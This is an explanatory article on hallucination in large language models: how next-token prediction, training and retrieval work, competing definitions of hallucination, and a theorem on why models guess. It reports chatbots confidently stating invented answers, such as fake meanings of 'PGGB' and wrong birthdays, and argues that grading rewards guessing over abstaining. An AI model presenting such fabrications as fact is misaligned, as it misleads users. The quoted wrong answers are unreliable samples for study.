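# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Statements Without Grounding in Training Data, Context or Persona

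## How a language model comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and people use them to look things up, summarise documents and play characters. Much of what the models write is accurate, but sometimes a model states as fact something that the material it draws on does not support. Researchers call this a hallucination, though they disagree on the exact definition.

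On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, replied that the letters can mean different things and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the four letters. None of the chatbots said that it did not know or asked where the user had come across the abbreviation.

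PGGB has real meanings. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among several genomes as one graph. PGGB also stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, which Kalai and colleagues place next to "I don't know" in a diagram. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did no better with the question. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record two answers from it in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT: "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)", a real company whose initials are not PGGB, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the initials but does not exist.

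### Predicting the next token

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) estimate in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* that a thousand words of English come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Words in other languages often break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

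Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. After "So long and thanks for", in the textbook's illustration, "all" receives 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then samples, which means that it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It generates a random number between 0 and 1; anything below 0.44 selects "all", anything from there to 0.77 selects "the", and so on up the scale. Suppose it draws "all". The program adds the word to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", in which "the" now has 0.77 and "your" 0.17. With the opening text taken as given, the probability of a longer continuation is the product of the steps:

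p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The continuation "all the" therefore comes up about a third of the time (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a low temperature, the same input produces nearly the same output each time, and raising the temperature makes the output vary more.

A language model answers a question by the same process. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The user's text, called the prompt, enters the model as a sequence of tokens. The training text included many lists of questions with their answers, along with books and web pages about Darwin, so the model gives a high probability to "Charles" as the next token. The program draws "Charles" and appends it to the sequence. "Darwin" then becomes the most probable token, and the program draws that. The user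 gets a correct answer, although the model has computed only which words were likely to come next.

At each step in this sequence, the model uses its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a list of books and authors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens for each parameter, far too many for the parameters to hold a copy of the text. They hold something more like tendencies for certain words to follow others. A model on its own, as Sharpton and colleagues point out, has no means of checking a claim against reality, and it produces accurate and invented statements by the same process and with the same fluency.

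The same mechanism can explain the wrong answers about PGGB. After "PGGB most commonly stands for", the likely continuation is a series of capitalised words, because the training text is full of abbreviations with their expansions. If that text linked these four letters only weakly to any one phrase, the probability is spread over many candidates, and the program still has to draw one of them. Once the reply contains "Perfect", the model computes what is likely to follow it, just as it did with "Charles". This account is a reconstruction, since the actual probabilities behind the three answers are not public. It fits a pattern described in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a factual question can give incompatible answers to it in separate samples.

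### Pretraining and post-training

The tendencies come from training, and the first stage is pretraining. Developers have the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, then adjust the parameters so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the penalty is 0.82 when the text continues with "all" and 2.53 when it continues with "that". Training lowers the average penalty. The model learns facts in the process, because parameters that link *A Room of One's Own* with Virginia Woolf help it predict sentences about the book.

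But the penalty measures how closely predictions match the training text, not whether they are true. The model still makes a prediction when the text holds no answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that opens "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" Sentences of this form are so common that some date is almost sure to follow, and if Kalai's birthday does not appear in the training text, a pretrained model may invent one. The text also ends at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and a model may produce a plausible account of later events even though it has no data about them.

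After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as if writing an exam. Developers then train it to answer as an assistant, a stage called post-training. One method, instruction tuning, continues the training on hundreds of thousands of questions and commands paired with suitable responses, such as a question about who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber* paired with the name Cao Xueqin. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model towards responses that human raters prefer. Several such techniques have reduced hallucination, but the PGGB answers show that none has ended it, since all three chatbots had been through post-training.

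### Context and retrieval

Training is over by the time a user types a question. The model then has only its parameters and its context to work from. The context is everything it receives at the time of the request: instructions, documents, search results and the earlier turns of the conversation. The user usually sees only part of this. Jurafsky and Martin show what a model might receive when someone asks for the capital of France. The text begins with the system prompt, an instruction from the operator that describes the model as "a helpful and knowledgeable assistant" and tells it to answer concisely and correctly. A marker and the user's question follow. The model predicts its answer as the continuation of the whole text.

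The context changes a model's predictions but not its parameters. If a user explains that PGGB is a genomics tool, the model will probably give sensible answers for the rest of that conversation, but the explanation will not help another user who asks the same model later. Context also has a maximum length, called the context window. A model cannot use text outside the window, and Sharpton and colleagues warn that it may use text inside the window poorly, because models attend unevenly across long inputs.

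Retrieval puts documents into the context. When a user asks about PGGB, the chatbot's software can search the web, find the summary of Garrison and colleagues' paper and add it to the context along with the question. "PanGenome Graph Builder" then becomes a very likely continuation. Many chatbots now have web search switched on by default, but the model still writes the answer token by token, from a longer text. It can misread the documents and attribute to a paper a result that isn't in it.

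### Abstention and calibration

A model abstains when it declines to answer or responds that it does not know. Any chatbot can do this, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. It adds that some questions have no available answer, regardless of a model's size or search ability, so better knowledge alone will never remove the need to abstain.

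Models differ widely in how often they make up an answer instead of abstaining. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models each received 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that expressly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Of the 11,399 responses, 66% correctly rejected the name and 33.6% classified a species that does not exist. The share of such classifications ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Every model received the same prompt, so the gap comes from the models themselves, and much of it from how developers train and grade them.

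Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be correct, so calibration matters. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on for every other probability. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. If a calibrated model gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy" a probability of 2%, that would be a good reason to abstain.

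Calibration does not guarantee that a model's statements are informative or true. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly but assigns each answer zero confidence. This model has no calibration error, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

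### Personas and the three kinds of grounding

A deployed model always speaks as some character, called a persona. The default persona is a helpful assistant, which the model acquires in post-training and the system prompt usually confirms. A prompt can assign a different one, such as a statistician reviewing a manuscript, a detective from a novel, or a voter of a given age and income. Sharpton and colleagues list this among the ordinary techniques of prompting and explain that a role brings out matching patterns from the training data. The model is still predicting the next token, but the persona changes which tokens are likely. If a prompt says "You are Charles Darwin, and the year is 1860" and then asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the answer is likely to begin with "I did", whereas the assistant's answer would likely begin with "Charles".

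When a model plays a persona, its statements can rest on persona data as well as on the training data and the context. Persona data is the profile, transcripts, survey answers or fictional text that define the persona. If a model playing Darwin mentions studying in Edinburgh and Cambridge, the record of Darwin's life supports the statement. A model playing a survey respondent may have only a four-line profile giving her age, town, job and vote at the last election. If the model then mentions her two daughters, nothing in the profile supports the statement, and because she is invented, it can't be checked against facts about the world either.

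Support of any of these kinds is grounding. The kinds can overlap, because persona data can be in the training data or in the context. Darwin's letters are presumably in the training data and the respondent's profile is in the context, but both are persona data because they determine who is speaking. The kinds can also conflict. Suppose a user pastes in a bookseller's catalogue that mistakenly credits *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Russel Wallace, and asks which author the catalogue names. The answer "Wallace" is grounded in the context, though it contradicts almost everything in the training data about who wrote the book. If the user had asked who wrote the book, the same answer would be a factual error copied accurately from the catalogue.

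## What counts as a hallucination

If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a model copies "Wallace" from a faulty catalogue, researchers would disagree about whether the answer is a hallucination. Some use the word for any plausible falsehood a language model produces. Others use it only for statements unsupported by the material the model should use, which would exclude "Wallace" because the catalogue supports it. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers defined the word for tasks in which a model always had a source text, then applied it to chatbots, which often have none.

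### From translation to chatbots

In computer vision, "hallucination" at first had a positive sense. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022), early papers used the word for programs that sharpen a picture or fill in a missing part by inventing detail. Later work on image captions used it for the mistake of mentioning an object that is not in the picture.

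Researchers in machine translation also used the word for a mistake. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this use to a 2019 paper about translations that become disconnected from the source sentence after a small change to it. Later definitions included milder cases. Ji and colleagues give two hallucinated translations of a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" contradicts the original, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" adds a mood and a companion.

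The best-known definitions come from research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) sampled 500 BBC articles and took five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by a journalist. Three annotators read each summary and marked any words the article did not support. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.

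Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as a span of words in a summary that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not there. In one example, an article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. Another system wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", in which "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article.

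Ji and colleagues extended the scheme to dialogue, translation and other tasks. They define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, contains an extrinsic one. This distinction differs slightly from that of Maynez and colleagues, who object to the sentence on Khan because the article does not support the claim that he had been mayor. If the article does not contradict the claim either, the sentence is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

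The scheme did not suit chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot who invented the telephone usually supplies no source. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed two new types in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality hallucination departs from verifiable facts about the world. It may contradict a known fact, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, or be a fabrication that nobody can verify, such as a "Parisian tiger" that died out because of the Eiffel Tower. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the response. Examples include a summary that puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the document names the Great Lakes region, and a solution to an equation that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

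*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division. *HAD* (2025), a project on detecting hallucinations, combines both halves by defining hallucination as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context.

Huang and colleagues apply the word "hallucination" very broadly in some cases. When a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris, they call this a faithfulness hallucination, although the reply is true and nothing in it is made up. Liu and colleagues would treat it as a failure to follow instructions. They make a similar distinction for agents, which are models that act through software. If a web page has buttons for "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", a model that reports that it is clicking "Submit" has hallucinated a button, while one that reads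 the page correctly but chooses the wrong button has made a planning error.

### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

Three of the researchers behind the 2022 survey later helped to redefine one of its terms, extrinsic hallucination. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a statement extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and the input context neither supports nor refutes it. They call a statement intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input context or merely unsupported by it. The older definition of extrinsic needed some repair because, when the user's question is the only source, every correct answer from memory counts as an extrinsic hallucination, since the question cannot confirm the answer.

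The same words can be extrinsic under one meaning and intrinsic under the other. One system that Maynez and colleagues tried referred to the "2016 London mayoral election" in its summary of the Goldsmith article. The year is right, but the article does not mention it, so "2016" is extrinsic under the definition Ji and colleagues used in 2022. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, it is intrinsic because the input does not support it, and it is not extrinsic if the training data includes reports of the election.

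Other statements fit only the newer meaning. When a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels, Bang and colleagues count the answer as an extrinsic hallucination. The older definition does not clearly apply, because there is no source to compare the answer with.

Both meanings appear in current papers. Liu and colleagues explain the term in the older sense, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the newer one. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) credits the training-data meaning to the 2022 survey, but that survey defines extrinsic hallucinations by the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) applies the word to output "inconsistent with training data or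 reality", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* has a similar phrase. That wording combines two tests, which give opposite results whenever the training data is wrong. A rate of extrinsic hallucinations is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they compared the output with.

### Falsehoods and ungrounded statements

OpenAI's paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Another common definition is output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The paper notes that its mathematical lower limit on error rates holds for both definitions, because it assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Under that assumption, every false statement is also ungrounded, so the rate of ungrounded statements is at least as high as the rate of falsehoods.

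The two definitions still differ. A model can make an ungrounded statement that happens to be true, and real training text contains errors, so a model can also repeat a falsehood that has grounding. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of statement:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Darwin", learned from many pages that name him. Not a hallucination on either definition. | "Wallace", copied from the faulty catalogue. A hallucination only if the word means a plausible falsehood. |
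| Ungrounded | A stranger's birthday, guessed correctly. A hallucination only if the word means an ungrounded statement. | "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as the meaning of PGGB. A hallucination on both definitions. |

Mathematical definitions can be broader than either of these. Cossio summarises one from a paper called *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which supposes that a function f gives the only correct output f(s) for every input s. If h[i] is the model after training stage i, the model hallucinates when

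∀i ∃s: h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

In words, however much the model is trained, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. On this definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output, f(s), is anything else. The paper concludes that every computable language model must hallucinate. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, because the two papers define hallucination differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses a definition that is strict in another way, comparing a response with a set of acceptable answers and counting even a correct response as a hallucination if its wording matches none of them.

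### Hard cases

OpenAI's researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that chose such dates at random would be right about once in 365 attempts. If hallucinations are falsehoods, that one answer is not a hallucination and the other 364 are, although the model produced them all in the same way. The grounding definition counts all 365 as hallucinations, which seems better, since the lucky answer gives a user no more reason to trust the model. But this definition is harder to apply. Bang and colleagues' own test of short answers compares each response with a reference answer, so a lucky guess passes as correct. Liu and colleagues exclude hedged claims such as "possibly 3 July" from their definition, because these do not present the date as fact,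 unless the model attaches a checkable probability.

Common misconceptions raise the opposite problem, because they are false but have plenty of support in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which Lin and colleagues would expect if models learn false answers by imitating human text. Surveys often list TruthfulQA among hallucination tests, but Bang and colleagues object that it measures factuality, because wrong answers to its questions often reflect errors in the training data. For example, Huang and colleagues call it a factuality hallucination when a model credits Edison, who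 improved on earlier designs, with inventing the light bulb, but Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination if the training data contains the same claim.

One rule is that a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traces false statements back to training text, gives the hypothetical example of a collection that contains both accurate news reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" is not hallucinating under this rule, because the conspiracy websites support its answer. The rule is very lenient, since in trillions of tokens most popular falsehoods probably have support on some page. A stricter rule would require the training text to support the statement on balance, but nobody has a simple way to compute that.

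The correct year in the Goldsmith summary is ungrounded if the article is the only permitted source. By that strict definition, the journalist's own summary also contains a hallucination, since it gives the year too. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a "factual hallucination" because it is true, but later writers mostly use that phrase, or "factuality hallucination", for a statement that conflicts with the facts. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions if they improve the summary, though they found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) were more favourable in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, where they found that much of the unsupported content was true and could give readers useful background. Whether to allow true additions depends on the use. A correct year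 does no harm in a news digest, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes needs every item to come from the notes.

A fact can also go out of date. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, and it replies that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. Bang and colleagues do not call this false answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. One could dispute this even on their own terms. The training data supports only the claim that Tokyo was the latest host as of September 2023, but the user will take the answer to mean that no Games have taken place since then.

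Both definitions need a further condition, which is that the model presents the statement as fact. Suppose a user asks for a story, and the model writes that a lighthouse keeper named Ada lived in Dover in 1911. The sentence may well be a plausible falsehood with no grounding in the training data, but few people would call it a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. Bang and colleagues make the same exception in a footnote, noting that inventing things is useful in fiction. Questions about fiction are less clear. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the context contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies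 general questions might accept it as true. Similar conflicts arise in role-play, where a true statement can be wrong for the character.

OpenAI's paper classifies miscounted letters as intrinsic hallucinations because the answer contradicts a word in the prompt, though they look more like slips than inventions. OpenAI's researchers asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* has a separate type for logical fallacies, and a miscount might fit there as well. If a miscount is a hallucination, so is a wrong answer to any sum in the prompt. Spelling mistakes such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?" fall outside the definition because they don't state anything false. Calling an error "confabulation", "bullshit" or "lying" adds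 a claim about whether the model in some sense knows better, which can't be settled by checking whether a statement is true or grounded.

### Separating hallucination from factuality

Bang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat hallucination and factuality as separate problems. Annotators can judge whether a statement is grounded using only the evidence that the model should have used, but judging whether it is true requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed a forecast of $2.3 billion. If a summary states that the company exceeded expectations, an annotator can mark the mistake without knowing whether either figure is right.

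The remedies also differ. Abstaining when unsure makes a model hallucinate less but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing knowledge. If a single score covered both problems, a developer could not tell which had improved.

Hajji and colleagues support the separation with the example of a document that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 1998 is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. They claim the older division between factuality and faithfulness would accept this answer because it treats any true statement as faithful. Their claim misreads Huang and colleagues, who have a category for answers that conflict with the context. The example does show, as the catalogue did, that someone has to decide whether the document or the world takes priority.

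Liu and colleagues build that decision into their definition. They ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which is whatever they treat as the truth, along with the part of it that the model can see and a policy for conflicts between sources. A response y to an input x is then a hallucination if

∃c ∈ C(y): T(x, c) = false

Here C(y) is the set of claims in the response, and T rates each claim as true, false or unknown. They present this definition as covering all the earlier ones, but it covers Ji and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations only if an evaluator treats everything the source leaves out as false. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so T would otherwise rate them as unknown, and the definition does not count unknown claims as hallucinations.

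### When nobody can inspect the training data

The main objection to defining hallucination by grounding is that, when a model answers from memory, grounding is often harder to check than truth. The evidence for such answers is the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer can inspect. An outsider can find out that PGGB does not stand for "Perfect Guard Group Buy", but not whether some page in DeepSeek's training data contains the phrase.

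Bang and colleagues use substitutes for the training data. They assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they generate 5,000 questions from its pages that such models should be able to answer. They also ask about invented things that no training data can describe, so anything specific a model states about them is ungrounded. They invent these by mixing words from the names of real species and medicines, or by having language models make up businesses, events and products, and then search for each name to confirm that it does not exist.

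The invented names meet the objection well, but the Wikipedia questions do so only partly, because a model's answer can conflict with Wikipedia and still have support elsewhere in its training data. Bang and colleagues' definition would not count that answer as a hallucination, but their test does. In practice the test measures agreement with Wikipedia, which is close to measuring factuality. Agnimo and colleagues more carefully refer to knowledge that a model "is expected to have encountered" in pretraining.

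Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can check a model's statements against it directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the training text of OLMo, an open model, for passages that match the model's output word for word. When OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool displays training documents that contain those words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tests whether counts of word sequences in a training set of 1.3 trillion tokens help predict hallucinations. *HALoGEN* sorts false statements by whether the training text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither.

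A training document can contain the same words as a model's claim without supporting it. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A factual claim could match a novel, or a page that quotes the claim to refute it. A model can also combine two documents into a true conclusion that neither of them states, and a search for matching words would miss this. Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones.

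The objection also applies in part to factuality. Liu and colleagues point out that no complete record of the world exists, so fact-checkers also rely on a substitute, such as Wikipedia on a certain date or a set of clinical guidelines. They recommend stating which substitute was used, and they propose tests in small artificial worlds such as chess, where a program can check each claim about the board. Anyone with the prompt can inspect the evidence it contains, but for answers from memory, testers mostly have to treat falsehood as a sign of missing grounding. This works well when the training data almost certainly covered the question correctly, but poorly for misconceptions and outdated facts.

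## Why training and grading lead models to guess

Kalai and colleagues avoid most disputes over definitions by assuming that every plausible text is either valid or an error, without deciding the hard cases. They ask how often a trained model will produce an error. They conclude that pretraining leads a model to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from correcting this. The four researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, released the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

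### From writing to judging

The argument about pretraining compares two tasks, writing text and judging it. Kalai and colleagues define a judging task called Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels a text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors chosen at random, each equally likely. Their examples include "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as a valid text and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" as an error.

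A language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above a chosen threshold are labeled valid. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the threshold is about 0.27%.

They then prove that a model that judges badly must also write badly, unless it is poorly calibrated:

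err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For questions with separate sets of answers, it is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the source of the training data.

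Suppose a model mislabels 10% of the examples about birthdays and δ is 0.01. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18, so at least 18% of the model's responses to birthday questions must be wrong dates.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the examples in the Is-It-Valid task. One of the two ways a model can mislabel a text is to accept an error, which means giving it a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the task with a probability of only half of 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there.

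The model may also reject a valid text because it gives it a low probability. If δ is small, the model must give the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training source. Few of those texts are valid, and each can receive a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of the total must go to errors.

In an extreme case, the training data happens to omit one person's birthday, although the source of that data would always give the date. A model that has no information about the date but always answers gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the examples, so err_iiv is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

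If this model is replaced with one that always answers "I don't know", err_iiv is still 0.5 because the new model also rejects the right date. But "I don't know" has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 in the training source, so δ is 1. The bound falls below zero, which is consistent with a model that never states a false date. The model avoids errors by departing from the distribution it was pretrained to match.

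### Facts that appear once

The bound is useful only if one can tell how badly a model judges. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues can estimate this from the training data alone. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot predict one person's birthday from other people's. OpenAI's announcement of the work illustrates this with photographs of pets. With enough photographs, a program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no program could learn to label them with each animal's birthday.

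The estimate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthday questions. This assumes that the questions cover the same mix of people as the training data, with famous people coming up more often.

Under this result, a model could memorise every fact it has seen only once. Its errors fall on people whose birthdays it has never seen, and the number of facts that appear once indicates how many such people there are. Similarly, if a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net are the only ones of their species there, the next butterfly caught has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

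The training data contains no information about the missing birthdays, so the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues can treat the correct dates as if they were chosen after training. Whatever the model has learned, it then mislabels on average half of the examples about those people. Doubling this half, as the bound requires, gives the whole missing mass.

The full theorem has a correction for sample size. With at least 99% probability,

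err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear once divided by the number N of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If sr is 20%, each question has 364 wrong answers and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples. This minimum falls below 8% for a million examples, and for ten thousand the theorem guarantees nothing. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large collections of facts.

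Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this bound. They describe one that memorises every answer in the training data. For an unfamiliar person, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can hardly be improved for facts of this kind.

Country capitals are the opposite case. The training text repeats almost all of them many times, so their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The same goes for Einstein's birthday, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary.

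Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). That version covered models that produce statements without a question, and it did not account for abstention. The newer theorem covers both questions and abstention. Miao and Kearns later tested how hallucination relates to the singleton rate and calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say those results largely agree with the theory.

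### Errors about familiar facts

Facts missing from the training data cannot explain every hallucination. Researchers mention their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet models often invent them. OpenAI's researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and named Harvard and MIT, respectively, as his university. Kalai completed his dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

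Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from a poor model, meaning one that represents the facts badly even though the training data contains them. They illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on.

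In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts one D. OpenAI's preprint attributes the difference to the model, assuming that both had similar training data.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models make errors about facts they know. They wrote biographical paragraphs that would fit either of two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of models and reasoning settings, the models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time when the names were the only options. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions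 about the relevant facts.

A companion test has 500 questions about everyday choices in which the tempting option cannot work. One group covers tasks that need a vehicle. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash a few streets away. DeepSeek chose the wrong option 182 times, Claude 81 times, GPT 44 times and Gemini 18 times.

Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training text outweigh the decisive detail in the prompt. Their mathematical account assumes much of this, since it supposes that the prompt does not change which of the two candidates the model favours. Their results are still a reason to treat the singleton bound as an incomplete explanation, because the number of facts that appear once would not have predicted these errors. The results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose bound covers any cause of bad judgement. Some of the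 errors, such as choosing to walk to the car wash, are also closer to faulty reasoning than to invented facts.

### How well the assumptions hold

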